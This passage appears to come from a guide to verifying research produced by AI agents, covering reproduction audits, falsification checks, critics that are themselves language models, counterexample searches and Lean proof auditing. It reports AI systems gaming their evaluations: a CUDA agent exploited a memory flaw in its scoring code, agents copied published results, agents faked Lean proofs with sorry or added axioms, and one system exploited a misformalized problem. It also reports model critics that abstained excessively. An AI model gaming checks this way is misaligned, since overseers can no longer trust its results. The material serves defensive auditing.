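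4. One agent runs the program while another reviews the evidence and decides whether more is needed. The first may repair file paths or software settings but may not change the method.
5. Each claim that can be tested by running code gets one of four outcomes: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

"Blocked" means something prevented a fair test. In one project, the agent-written report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and got 30.66. The supposed trained-model file was actually a web page, probably from a failed download, so the lower score was not evidence against the paper.

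The researchers started with 188 projects by one automated research system and excluded 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. They audited the remaining 96 by hand as a standard for comparison. In 28 projects, the code did not support the paper's description. The most common problems were a method that differed substantially from the one described (10 projects) and leakage of test data or labels into development (7).

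Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code did not match the paper's description. For example, one paper credited an improvement to a specific way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different technique. An auditor who only re-ran the experiments would have passed all eight. ReAgent flagged seven of them by inspecting the code.

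ReAgent's verdicts still need a human check, so it is better suited to finding places where a person should look than to rejecting papers on its own. Its findings on the code agreed with the manual audit in 78% of projects, and its findings from running the code agreed in 91%. Both agreed in 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex, a general coding agent, using the same language model. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 projects for problems in the code and that 16 of those were false alarms.

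### Real numbers from a worthless experiment

Even a perfect trace only shows where a number came from. *AutoResearch* states, "Provenance integrity is not a certificate of scientific validity." Ifargan and colleagues had their system choose its own research questions for ten papers. The tables correctly represented the analysis in all ten, but two papers contained fundamental errors. The conclusions in one went beyond its analysis, and the analysis in the other was wrong.

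Liu and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Their agent was supposed to compare eight cross-validation methods, which estimate a model's accuracy by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The experiment ran without errors, but all eight methods had a bias of exactly zero. The agent wrote a complete paper about the results, and the registry accepted every number because each zero was a real measurement in the logs. In a second attempt, a person told the agent to check whether the methods produced different outcomes. The new experiment found differences, so the paper could at least begin to compare the methods.

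## Reproducing an empirical result and trying to refute it

Reproducing a result shows that it is stable, but a worthless experiment can also produce stable results. For example, rerunning the experiment in which all eight methods had a bias of exactly zero would produce eight zeros again. An operator therefore has to reproduce the result and also try to refute it by looking for conditions under which the claim fails.

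### Five checks in order of cost

| Check | What success makes unlikely | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code in a clean environment with the same seeds | Invented numbers, missing files, results that depend on one machine's setup | Any mistake in the code, since the rerun repeats it |
| Rerun with new seeds | A lucky run | The same mistakes, and an unfair comparison |
| Rebuild the code from the paper alone | Coding slips, and a paper that misdescribes its method | Faults in the data or in the method itself |
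| Vary the defensible analysis choices | A result that hangs on one arbitrary choice | A bias that all the variants share |
| Replicate on new data | Quirks of the original data | A wrong explanation of a real effect |

In the running example, rerunning a lucky seed gives 72.2 percent every time, so it takes new seeds to reveal the luck.

The order can change from project to project. If a model takes weeks to train, rerunning the code may take more time and compute than anything else in the table, while reanalyzing saved predictions takes almost none.

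SCORE, a large project on the credibility of social science, carried out three of these checks. Its teams sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. When they reran the original code for 143 papers, about 9% of the results were completely different and another 14% were only roughly the same, The New York Times (2026) reported. For another 100 papers, at least five teams per paper each reanalyzed the original data in their own way. About 75% reached the original conclusion and 2% reached the opposite one, according to Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*. On new data, 49% of 274 claims replicated with statistical significance. The three checks used different papers and different measures of success,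 so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a successful rerun clearly does not establish that a result will hold up under a different analysis or on new data.

### Rerunning the original code

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues ran a randomized trial of this check in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). At seven events in 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. Each team received a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks.

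The human-only teams reproduced the results in 94% of cases, the AI-assisted teams in 91% and the AI-led teams in 37%. The last figure is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and the researchers call it a lower bound. The comparison between the other two groups may stay relevant for longer. The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found significantly fewer major coding errors. As in the ReAgent audit, code could reproduce the published numbers and still be unsound.

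Machine-learning papers are harder to rerun. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had agents check all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments where they could, and compared the results. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that, among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers and more than 40% in 34.

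These figures don't mean that the unreproduced claims are false. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the causes of failure as broken code, missing files, incomplete instructions, outdated dependencies and results that did not match. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. A good part of the shortfall was due to limited resources, since the median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that had never run, had stopped early or had needed more hardware than it had.

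Some of the mismatches were real, though. One paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and over $100,000 for 17 papers. Hugging Face's public challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), had far smaller budgets, offering early participants $20 in computing credit. Participants used coding agents to try to reproduce ICML papers and published logs of their attempts, which an automated judge checked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

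Those 242 papers are a good reason not to accept a single agent's "failed to reproduce". An operator should ask why the reproduction failed, because only a full run with a different result counts against the claim. ReAgent would label a crash or a reduced experiment "blocked".

### Rebuilding from the paper alone

An agent that gets the original code can repeat its bugs without noticing them. Writing the code from scratch avoids this, but agents succeed at it much less often. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning papers with different amounts of released material. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without the trained models, and 12% of those without code. Another model, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15% of the papers without code.

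Social science is easier in this respect, because most analyses are regressions that run in minutes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested seven combinations of language model and agent software on 48 papers that human experts had already verified as fully reproducible. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read the paper and wrote out its methods without any results. It also produced blank copies of the tables.
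2. The agent received the methods, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote a new program for each table. It could not see the paper or its code. In early trials where the agents had access to the results, they had often just copied them.
3. A program compared each number with the original.
4. Another agent traced the differences to their causes.

The reproduced regression coefficients, which measure the size and direction of an effect, had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With the best combination, over 80% of the reproduced coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These percentages leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. The best combination produced 81% of all the coefficients in the papers, so it got the right sign for about three quarters of the total.

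Since all 48 papers were known to be reproducible, the study also shows how often a rebuild fails to reproduce a sound result. Even the best combination got the wrong sign for 9% of the coefficients it produced, so an operator who rejected every result that failed a rebuild would reject many sound ones. The most common cause was a problem in the paper itself. For example, one paper did not explain how its data coded party membership, and one agent took code 100 to mean Democrats when the correct code, which another agent used, was 200.

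A single rebuild is also quite noisy. Kohler and colleagues reran 20 papers twice with two of the combinations. The overall grade for a table rarely moved by more than one step, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent. For the combinations with known costs, a rebuild costs an average of $1 to $8 per paper, so running several is affordable. If three independent rebuilds match each other but not the paper, the paper deserves a close look. If all three differ from each other, the methods section is probably too vague.

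Operators can also usefully test their own agents' drafts by giving a second agent only the methods section and the data. The second agent will often have trouble reproducing the result where the description is incomplete or doesn't match the code.

### Varying the analysis

Vague methods can also hide how much a result depends on the researchers' choices. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce a 2022 study of old, metal-poor stars around the center of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed that these stars are concentrated toward the center, but the agents could not match the published size of the group, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). The stated selection rule also gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis had used 18,000 to 20,000.

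The researchers then listed the choices the paper had left open: three ways to define the sample, two ways to treat the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and two ways to treat a known offset in the distance data. The agents ran all 12 combinations. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the other estimates were scattered evenly across the range, at least one would land within 0.05 of 2.70 more than half the time. The researchers followed good practice by fixing the 12 analyses in advance and not using the published value to choose them, but they had known that value since their first attempt.

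A better reason to believe the matching analysis is that it corrected for the offset, and the original paper mentioned a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds. Astronomers measure a star's distance by its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. At the distance of the galactic center, about 8 kiloparsecs, the parallax is 0.125 milliarcseconds, so the correction is 16% of it. The agents had read the number but did not connect it with the later calculation until they saw its effect on the results.

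Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, which each left open at least one choice in calculating the reported number. They stress that these gaps are not errors, but an agent writing its own paper can easily close them by listing every choice it made, running the reasonable alternatives and reporting the whole range. All 12 analyses show that the stars concentrate toward the center, but an agent that reports a scale of 2.70 kiloparsecs needs to explain why it prefers one analysis over the others.

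### The falsification-first standard

An agent can vary an analysis to support a claim or to try to refute it. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly try to refute claims. A programming agent gets quick feedback because faulty code fails its tests. An agent that analyzes existing data has no such check, since more analysis only adds to the explanations that the data can support. Ruling out explanations requires new measurements, preferably from an experiment for which the competing explanations predict different results.

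Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and less depression and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported an increase of 0.0005 points per nanomole (p = 0.855).

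The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. Converted to the same unit, the second estimate is an increase of 0.005 points, with an interval from a decrease of 0.050 to an increase of 0.060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. Still, someone who read only one summary would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other, and the agents' instructions determined which summary each agent wrote.

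Under the proposed standard, a claim based on existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known they should do this, but serious attempts took time they could spend on the next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, so leaving out those attempts becomes hard to excuse. Fa and Culjak want journals to require a runnable analysis package so that reviewers can have their own agents try to refute the main claim.

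Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a sequence of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines the results as e-values. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it works only on existing databases, and one of its false positives came from reading a statistical association as evidence that a gene had a regulatory role. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents' conclusions in the empirical sciences to count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This rule is demanding in biology but much easier to follow in machine learning, where an agent can usually run the decisive experiment itself.

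### Six attacks

For a claim that a new method improves a score, these attacks cover the most common ways to be wrong:

| Attack | What the critic does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | Gives the baseline as much tuning and training time as the new method | The gap closes |
| Removal of the mechanism | Switches off or scrambles the part that supposedly causes the gain | The gain remains |
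| Shuffled labels | Trains on randomly reassigned labels | Test accuracy stays above chance |
| Leakage test | Finds test examples, or near-copies of them, in the training data and scores again without them | The gain shrinks |
| Exploit of the scoring code | Submits empty or random answers, and tries to raise the score without doing the task | A useless submission scores well |
| Alternative explanation | Names another possible cause and runs an experiment in which the two predict different results | The other prediction comes true |

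Operators should try to exploit the scoring code before the project starts, because a flaw there can invalidate every later result. The standard example is the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It wrote kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's chips, and the company reported that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Outside users could not confirm this, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana AI publicly acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The company said it had since made the evaluation more robust and would revise its paper.

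Rerunning the same evaluation code would have reproduced the false speedups. Evaluation code can produce false speedups if it computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory, where a kernel can copy it instead of computing it. The operator can prevent this by running the kernel in a separate process with fresh inputs and cleared memory.

Another good safeguard is to compare the result with a rough physical limit. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes of data on a chip that reads 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds would then point to a fault in the evaluation, even if repeated measurements agreed.

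### Three attacks on the running example

Suppose the new training method has passed its confirmatory test. Over 29 new seeds per method, it beats the usual method by 1.2 points (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.6), so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. According to the agent's paper, the method works because it shows the classifier difficult images more often.

The critic checks for leakage first because this test needs no training. It compares the 10,000 test images with the training images and finds near-copies of 300 of them. If the usual method gets 71% of those 300 right and the new method has memorized them all, the new method gains 300 × 0.29 = 87 images, or 0.87 points. Leakage could therefore explain most of the improvement. The critic rescores the saved predictions on the other 9,700 images and finds that the gap is still 1.2 points, so the claim survives this test.

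**Tuned baseline.** The frozen plan required the same amount of tuning for both methods, but the attempt record shows that the agent tried 40 settings for the new method and only four for the usual one. The critic tries 36 more settings for the usual method, picks the best using separate validation images, and trains it with 29 new seeds. The usual method improves by 0.6 points, which leaves the new method ahead by 0.6, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.0. The new method still does better, but by half as much as before.

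To remove the proposed mechanism, the critic randomly swaps the difficulty ratings between images and retrains the classifier with the new method. The classifier still sees some images more often than others, but no longer because of their difficulty. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 0.3. The agent's explanation has failed, and most of the remaining gain seems to come from something else in the training recipe.

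The agent can now report that its recipe beats a well-tuned baseline by about 0.6 points on this kind of image, but it can't say that difficult images are the reason. If the critic had stopped after confirming the 1.2-point gain, the paper would have been wrong about the size of the effect and its cause.

### When the critic is another language model

Operators often assign such criticism to a second agent or to the same agent in a different role. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether this reduces the false discovery rate, the share of approved claims that are false. It ran five language models in pipelines that propose, criticize and try to falsify claims about biomedicine, synthetic statistical experiments and scientific novelty.

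The pipelines failed in opposite directions, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain". In many conditions the false discovery rate was undefined because the pipeline had approved nothing. GPT-5.4 labeled nearly all claims as valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. A critic that approves everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives, so this one filtered out very little. The false discovery rate rose for every model tested when it repeatedly refined its own work.

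All of these models have successors, so the specific biases may be gone. An operator should still test a critic on a mix of claims known to be true or false before relying on it, and should count approvals, rejections and abstentions separately, because a critic that never approves anything would look harmless if judged only by its false discovery rate.

A critic is more useful if it has to produce new evidence. A model that only rereads its own text can make a weak claim sound more convincing without testing it, which may be why self-refinement backfired. A critic that runs a test can discover its own mistakes. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, built an agent that compares papers with their code. It has to cite specific places in both, and a separate adversarial pass then tries to refute its findings.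 About half of the findings also came with a check that a person could run. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and a further 8.3% trivial, so most of the objections they reviewed were worth reading. The study doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

The critic also has to be independent of the agent that wrote the paper. It should work from the raw files rather than the author's summary, preferably use a different model, and have its own budget for experiments. The author should not decide which criticisms count. In the two projects of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents consulted several review tools. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that these tools raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made,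 but the agents largely failed to act on them. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. An operator can prevent this by blocking the paper until the author has answered each serious objection with a run or changed the claim.

Finally, abstaining should cost the critic something. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention loses *a* points. A critic that is right with probability *p* does better by giving a verdict if

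*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*a*, that is, if *p* > (*L* − *a*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, the critic should give a verdict only if it is more than 75% sure. If it loses one point for abstaining, the threshold falls to 50%. It is an open question whether a language model responds to such a rule as the formula predicts, so the operator should test that too. A simpler way to discourage abstentions is to accept "uncertain" only if the critic names the experiment that would settle the matter and, if the budget allows, runs it.

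## Searching for counterexamples and checking proofs

One counterexample refutes a claimed theorem, whereas an experiment can support a claim about averages even if some runs go the other way. Operators should search for counterexamples before anyone reads the proof, because a search often takes minutes and a careful reading can take weeks.

### A procedure for theoretical claims

Suppose the agent in the running example adds to its paper the theoretical claim that if three classifiers are each right more than half the time, then so is their majority vote.

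1. Write the exact statement, with everything it assumes. This one covers any three classifiers and any set of test images, and it assumes nothing about how their errors are related.
2. Test small, extreme and degenerate cases. With one or two images, each classifier has to get everything right, so the vote does too. Three copies of one classifier vote exactly as a single copy would. The claim survives.
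3. Search for a counterexample. With four images there are 4,096 possible tables of right and wrong answers, and none contradicts the claim. With five images there are 32,768, and some do. For example, all three classifiers may get the first two images right, while each of the other three images has only one classifier right, a different one each time. Each classifier then scores 60%, and the vote scores 40%.
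4. If the search finds nothing, attack each lemma (intermediate result) in the same way.
5. Only then check the proof, line by line or in Lean.

A simulation with independent errors and 60% accuracy would put the vote near 65% every time, because it assumes independence and the claim doesn't. An optimization solver can find the worst case without that assumption. The three classifiers can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on an image, and the solver treats the share of images with each pattern as an unknown. It then minimizes the vote's accuracy while keeping each classifier at 50% or more. The minimum is 25%, for test sets of any size. The agent can make its theorem true by assuming independent errors, but classifiers trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

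Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, 2026) also recommend running code on small cases before attempting a general proof, and breaking the problem into lemmas. To review a proof, they had the model write a report, check the report for invented objections, and revise it. This process found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction was only statistically consistent, meaning it could fail with a tiny probability.

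Citations need checking, just as lemmas do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof by an agent called Rethlas that relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book. The agent's instructions required it to quote every cited result in full. To avoid copying from the book, it cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part that the proof needed.

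### What a finite search is worth

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39. At *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Pólya conjectured that, for every *N* from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to *N* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The conjecture first fails at *N* = 906,150,257, so an agent that had checked the first 900 million cases would have found no exception.

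Random sampling can miss even a large cluster of exceptions. Pólya's conjecture fails for most *N* between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079, a stretch of about 338,000 numbers. A random sample of 1,000 values up to a billion would miss the whole stretch 71% of the time. If *m* random cases show no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/*m* of the range sampled. The conjecture could still be false, because a single exception is enough to disprove it.

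When a search finds no counterexample, the report should give the range searched and the method, for example "no counterexample for any *N* up to 10<sup>8</sup>, by exhaustive computation". A phrase like "strong numerical evidence" leaves out where the search stopped.

A finite check is a proof only if an argument covers all the remaining cases. Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 by reducing it to a finite list of cases, which a computer then checked.

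### The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample anyone can check

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from the partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close enough together land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses the first. The one-dimensional case is easy because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line.

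In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Checking it takes two calculations. One is to substitute the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

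The other check is to work out the nine partial derivatives and expand the determinant. Every term with a variable cancels, leaving −2. Testing the determinant at enough points can also prove this. The determinant has degree at most 18, so if it equals −2 at every point of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid, it equals −2 everywhere. Testing only a few points would not be enough. The arithmetic should use exact fractions, because rounded decimals can hide a small difference.

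Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does all this in a few lines of code. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had passed verification by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also checks the determinant and the three points in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

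Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have more than 1,300 unwanted terms, all of which have to vanish. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Tao also explains that the three points arise because the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial.

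The counterexample extends to every higher dimension if the map leaves the extra coordinates unchanged. Gao (2026) constructs many more in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. The two-dimensional case is still open, and Liu says experts mostly care about that one. A report that an agent "disproved the Jacobian conjecture" should therefore specify the dimensions.

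Other problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 of them, most still unsolved, in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. They accept an exact formula for a constant if it matches the known value to as many as 20 digits, but they treat a match as a strong conjecture that still needs a proof. Some mathematical objects can be checked completely. In August 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check this in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

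### The unit-distance conjecture: a counterexample that needs a proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2*n*. He found that a rescaled grid gives about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

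OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved this. There is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. The new proof replaces these numbers with number systems, called number fields, with many more elements of absolute value 1. It takes a bounded piece of each system and projects it onto the plane. The difficult part is showing that suitable number fields exist.

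Nobody can check the disproof by drawing the points and counting pairs. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a simplified proof by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives an explicit δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs reaches 2*n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, later raised δ to 0.014, but reaching 2*n* pairs still takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> points.

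So people had to read the argument. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on the blog Xena, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard recalls that the announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians who had checked the proof, "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted".

The readers also simplified the proof. The model had used many prime numbers and had to balance how many it used against the complexity of the number field. Sawin read the proof and saw that a single prime was enough if one used higher powers of it, and that known theorems supply the fields. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". It was correct, but the simpler version is much easier to check.

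### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that the kernel's acceptance does not show that the statement expresses the intended problem, or that the result is new or important.

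An agent can also submit a file that appears to pass without proving what it should. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list ways an agent can do this in a benchmark of 68 open problems. The table covers the main ones and adds misformalization.

| Fault | What the file contains | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished step | The word `sorry` in place of a proof | List the axioms the theorem depends on; `sorry` appears as `sorryAx` |
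| Added axiom | The hard part, declared as an assumption | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Different statement | A theorem that resembles the problem | Compare it with a trusted copy |
| Changed definition | A new meaning of "prime", say, that makes the theorem trivial | Compare every definition the statement uses |
| Skipped check | Code that adds a theorem without the kernel's approval | Replay the whole proof through the kernel in a clean installation |
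| Misformalization | A correct proof of a trusted statement that is itself wrong | Audit the statement |

Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, handles everything except the last row. The operator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

Misformalizations are easy to write. When Lean divides natural numbers, it drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. If a theorem assumes that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is at least 1, and the formal version uses natural-number division, the assumption becomes "0 is at least 1". Because this is false, any conclusion can be proved from it.

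A title can also suggest a stronger result than the formal statement. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a complete Lean proof, using only the standard axioms, that no single constant *C* works in the bound *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>. This is weaker than OpenAI's result because the exponent could still tend to 1. The qualifier "uniform-constant" is accurate but easy to overlook.

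### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 on erdosproblems.com, a website that collects Erdős's questions. The Lean proof was correct, but the problem it solved was much easier than the one Erdős and his colleagues originally posed.

The powers of 3, 4 and 7 form three lists, which are 1, 3, 9, 27, …; 1, 4, 16, 64, …; and 1, 7, 49, 343, …. For these bases, the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), where *d* is the base, are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. If the fractions for some choice of bases add up to at least 1, is every sufficiently large number a sum of entries from the bases' lists, with each entry used at most once?

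A short argument shows that it is. Merge the lists in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every whole number is such a sum if no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. Let *x* be the next entry. If *d*<sup>*e*</sup> is the next unused power of base *d*, then *d*<sup>*e*</sup> is at least *x*, and the powers of *d* already used add up to

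(*d*<sup>*e*</sup> − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, which is what the criterion requires.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, leaves out the 1s and possibly other small powers, and requires that the bases have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the merged list then starts with 3, so Brown's criterion fails at the first term. Erdős restated the problem in two collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment in which Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

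Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, commented in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion Nguyễn started in 2025. He confirmed that the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked, but said that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried the easy one. The Lean statement agreed with the website, so someone had to go back to the 1996 paper to find the problem.

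In other cases, the result depends on how the problem is formalized. Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formalization. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

### Auditing a formal statement

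These checks can all expose a wrong statement, though passing them doesn't prove that it is right.

1. Compare the statement with the earliest source, and write down which meaning it gives to any ambiguous word.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original problem to translate the Lean statement into ordinary language, then compare the two.
3. Look up every definition, and check the type of every number. Subtraction needs care as well as division: for natural numbers, Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0.
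4. Prove that the assumptions can hold, for example by checking them for the bases 3, 4 and 7.
5. Prove some known consequences. If the problem has a solved special case, it should follow from the formal statement.
6. Try to prove the negation. If an agent quickly disproves something that experts believe, the formal statement is the first suspect.
7. Look hard at an easy proof. If a standard Lean command settles a famous problem, the statement is probably wrong.
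8. Remove each assumption in turn. If the proof still works, either the theorem is stronger than anyone asked for or the assumption does not say what it should.

Some of these checks would have raised suspicions about problem 124. Its easy proof covers all whole numbers, although the problem was only about large ones, and it doesn't require the bases to have no common factor.

### How often informal proofs and AI graders fail

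Most AI proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, and many are wrong. In February 2026, the First Proof project tested AI systems on ten lemmas from mathematicians' unpublished research. Liu reports that an OpenAI model solved about five and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six. In a second round with four AI systems, at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of ten new problems. Aletheia also worked through 700 Erdős problems. Graders judged 137 of its solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Lean could have helped separate the flawed solutions from the correct ones, but it could not have shown which correct proofs answered the question Erdős intended.

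AI graders miss many of the errors. The table shows Liu's reported results for OSVerify, a checker in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. It gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
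| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. FirstProof-Eval, which uses the First Proof problems, contains 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions. Even the best method would accept about 22 of the invalid solutions and about 33 of the valid ones, so 40% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. The researchers deliberately used a weak language model to imitate what happens when problems are too hard for a model to handle reliably. Stronger models should do better on these problems, but may do just as badly on harder ones.

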